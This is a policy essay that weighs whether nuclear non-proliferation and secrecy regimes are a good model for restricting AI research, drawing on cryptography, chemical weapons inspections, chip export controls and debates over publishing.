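Leaks do the most damage where secrecy would otherwise work best. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one by the philosopher Toby Ord on the Manhattan Project. Ord argues that even if AI laboratories were as secure as Los Alamos, important ideas would leak about as fast as they did from the Manhattan Project, and rivals would stay close behind. A ban on the research itself has an advantage over secrecy because a group that has obeyed it has no finished idea to leak.

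GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography offers a rough check of the model. The basic concept appeared in the open literature six years after GCHQ developed it. If 20 outside groups had each had a 5 per cent chance per year of discovering it, the probability of a wait that long would have been 0.2 per cent. With two groups, it would have been 54 per cent. Two is close to the number of groups known to have been looking: Diffie and Hellman at Stanford, and Ralph Merkle at Berkeley.

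But this is a weak test, because a single wait of six years is compatible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, with a true average of anything from under two years to more than 200. The dates also conflict with the assumption that the chance of discovery stays constant, because the MIT group found RSA within months after Diffie and Hellman described what to look for. The model is useful for comparing a partial control with a nearly complete one, but it can't predict when somebody will find a particular idea.

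### Private companies and commercial demand

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Hatz lists this among the differences that researchers consistently raise. Private leadership makes control harder, because a company can pay for its own research, go to court or set up abroad. But the American born-secret rule already covers private nuclear research, and a single letter in June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two models.

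*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the Atomic Energy Act as a "ready precedent" for classifying sensitive AI research, including work done outside government. As support, it cites the lack of widely publicised reports of non-state actors having nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that the law worked, because terrorists also lacked reactors and enrichment plants. The paper notes that atomic weapons "required infrastructure".

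Commercial demand is probably a more serious difference. The government kept its rules on encryption products while few people wanted encryption, then gave them up within a few years of online trade starting to grow. AI companies already have customers. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn add that companies profit by making their models widely available, and that export controls encourage the countries they cut off to develop substitutes.

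Customers pay for what a model can do, and a company can usually sell that without explaining how it trained the model. Demand therefore makes products harder to restrict but gives companies a reason to keep their methods secret.

Low demand may also explain some of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons mainly because most governments weighed the pros and cons and decided against them. Controls had to stop only the few that wanted the bomb. Far more companies and governments want advanced AI, so the same controls would face much more pressure.

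That could change if people came to fear the technology. Nuclear power had paying customers too, but a public backlash over safety is generally thought to have held it back severely, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). A serious AI accident might have a similar effect, though most of the nuclear backlash was against power stations near people's homes, and a training method has no physical site for residents to oppose.

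### Peaceful and harmful uses

The Bulletin's article says that AI has no equivalent of the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes. That distinction was less sharp than the article suggests, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But inspectors can at least measure how far the uranium has been enriched, whereas a training algorithm has no comparable property to measure.

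Like AI, chemistry has many peaceful uses and a large private industry, yet governments have agreed to inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five sets of international security arrangements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. A member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the suspected country may not refuse. Inspections don't guarantee compliance, since Syria used chemical weapons while it belonged to the treaty, but they show that a treaty can be checked even when a technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. However, chemical inspectors can take samples to test for banned substances, which would not work for banned ideas.

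Some of the researchers in Hatz's review would separate peaceful AI work from military work by checking hardware, or by designing permitted and restricted systems so that inspectors can tell them apart. Both approaches suit limits on training runs better than limits on ideas. The distinction between peaceful and military work matters less to people who fear superintelligence itself, because they want to stop very large general training runs whatever the developer's purpose.

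### What files and people carry

AI also differs from the older fields in how much know-how a single file can hold. According to a study of compute controls cited by Hatz, the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on chips. But the weights don't include instructions for training a better model.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that publication most helps people who can use a result but could not have found it themselves, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight therefore helps strong followers most, since world-class laboratories may find it anyway and beginners can't use it. Published code helps weaker groups, since strong ones could write it from the paper, and published model weights help people who can't afford the training run. Keeping a method secret while releasing the weights would slow some competitors but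 would not stop a criminal who wants a finished tool.

An early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 while holding back the larger versions because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond that many people can recreate a model from a paper, while very few could have had the original insight. The students showed that OpenAI had published too much to keep the model scarce, but they did not show that keeping the method secret would have failed.

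Know-how also spreads when people move. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the movement of AI experts can make export controls largely ineffective over time, and uses cryptography as its example. The argument is plausible, but cryptography spread mainly through papers and code. Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron would be a better example because it spread with his students. Some AI know-how, such as a published training method, spreads as cryptography did, but the skill to manage thousands of chips spreads more like the skill to build a cyclotron.

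### Few laboratories and scarce chips

AI's dependence on chips makes it look more like nuclear weapons than cryptography. Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model, but they describe a highly concentrated chip industry. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. Few laboratories can afford the largest training runs, and most of those already keep their methods secret. A government that wanted to limit who learned about a new method would therefore already have some of the cooperation that Leo Szilard had to beg for in 1939.

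There are good reasons to doubt that restricting chips can limit AI the way restricting uranium limits nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and the number needed for a given task keeps falling. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

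Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed ability. The best model in the world will probably need an enormous number of chips for some time, so chip controls can limit how many organisations build one. The ability to help a beginner engineer smallpox is a fixed target, and it becomes cheaper to reach after the first model does so. She estimates that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. The cost of the technology covered by nuclear controls never fell nearly that fast.

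### When publication helps defenders

Publishing dangerous knowledge can also help people protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders in different fields. When a researcher reveals a software flaw, the developer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the Internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Disclosure therefore often favours defenders, at least if the developer has had time to prepare the patch.

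In other fields, defenders gain less from publication. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Details of a new virus may not lead to a vaccine, as decades of work on HIV have shown. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country make nuclear bombs but doesn't help anyone build shelters against them.

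Shevlane and Dafoe thought in 2020 that AI was often closer to the master key than to the software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently used an artificial voice to imitate a chief executive by phone. People can't easily stop recognising one another by voice, and software that checked every call for fakes would be costly and intrusive. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases. They left out the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion is only part of a case for secrecy.

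The balance now seems to vary between uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders, who can examine their own systems before an attacker does. They cite earlier search tools, which were freely available and became standard equipment for defence. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account of software, provided that defenders act on what they find, but hospitals, schools and power companies are often slow to do so. Defenders are worse placed in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update.

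None of this settles whether to publish a better training method, because such a method makes every use of AI cheaper, including defensive ones, rather than revealing one flaw that somebody can then fix. Its effect therefore depends on who can afford to apply it. If the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, as Scher and colleagues believe, cheaper training also brings that danger closer. Publication would then help only if the method also made AI safer.

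### Non-proliferation as a model for AI

Some of the best-known supporters of AI non-proliferation would not restrict ideas. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, published a strategy in 2025. By Toner's account, its non-proliferation part consists of tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards into models so they refuse to help with attacks. These measures are meant to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other malicious users. For rivalry between great powers, the strategy relies on deterrence, because each side could sabotage the other's attempt to dominate AI.

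The writer Sebastian Mallaby has called in *Foreign Affairs* for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. One study in Hatz's review argues that the nuclear treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A country that is behind in AI may suspect the same of a ban on research.

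Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation would fail and do harm. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that a state or rich company can easily afford to train them. Controls would concentrate AI in a few firms, so a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it. Governments that trusted the controls might neglect other defences and be unprepared when somebody stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather protect the likely targets of attacks, for example by securing computer networks and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

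The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that restrictions can gain "a few months" at most, because openly available models follow so closely behind the best ones. Its estimate of the gap is reasonable for today's market, where companies may publish methods and release weights, but is a weaker guide to what a strict regime could achieve. The essay accepts that governments could go further by restricting open models and access to capable ones, but objects that this would give officials control over what people may publish and research.

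They also give an example of a narrower rule on know-how. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the Internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime by giving instructions. A rule like that leaves general knowledge unrestricted, so it would not slow an AI researcher who publishes a better method for anyone to use.

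Horowitz and Kahn object to the nuclear comparison for a different reason. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so keeping a state just short of its first bomb achieves a great deal. AI becomes more useful by degrees, and a country with the second-best model gets most of the benefit. They accept that export controls can gain time, and say the policy question is how to use that time. They also concede that AI could become more like the bomb if superintelligence gave its maker a lasting advantage.

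Toner takes a position between the two camps. She calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", and supports limited measures to lengthen it, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. She argues that governments should use that time to prepare, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment and helping power companies improve their security. She opposes trying to keep an ability scarce forever, because enforcement would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

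Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is worth making even where the technologies differ, because it provides useful concepts, helps people avoid past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study the history, but a precedent can make a research ban easier to imagine without being evidence that the ban would work.

Much of the disagreement comes from people worrying about different dangers. Toner says her argument does not apply to AI systems that escape human control, a danger she is much less confident society could adapt to. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that danger speculative, but they grant that non-proliferation might be necessary if future AI were a superintelligence. Their objections are therefore strongest against permanent controls meant to stop criminals and terrorists. Their practical argument, that knowledge is widespread and training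 keeps getting cheaper, still applies to a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.
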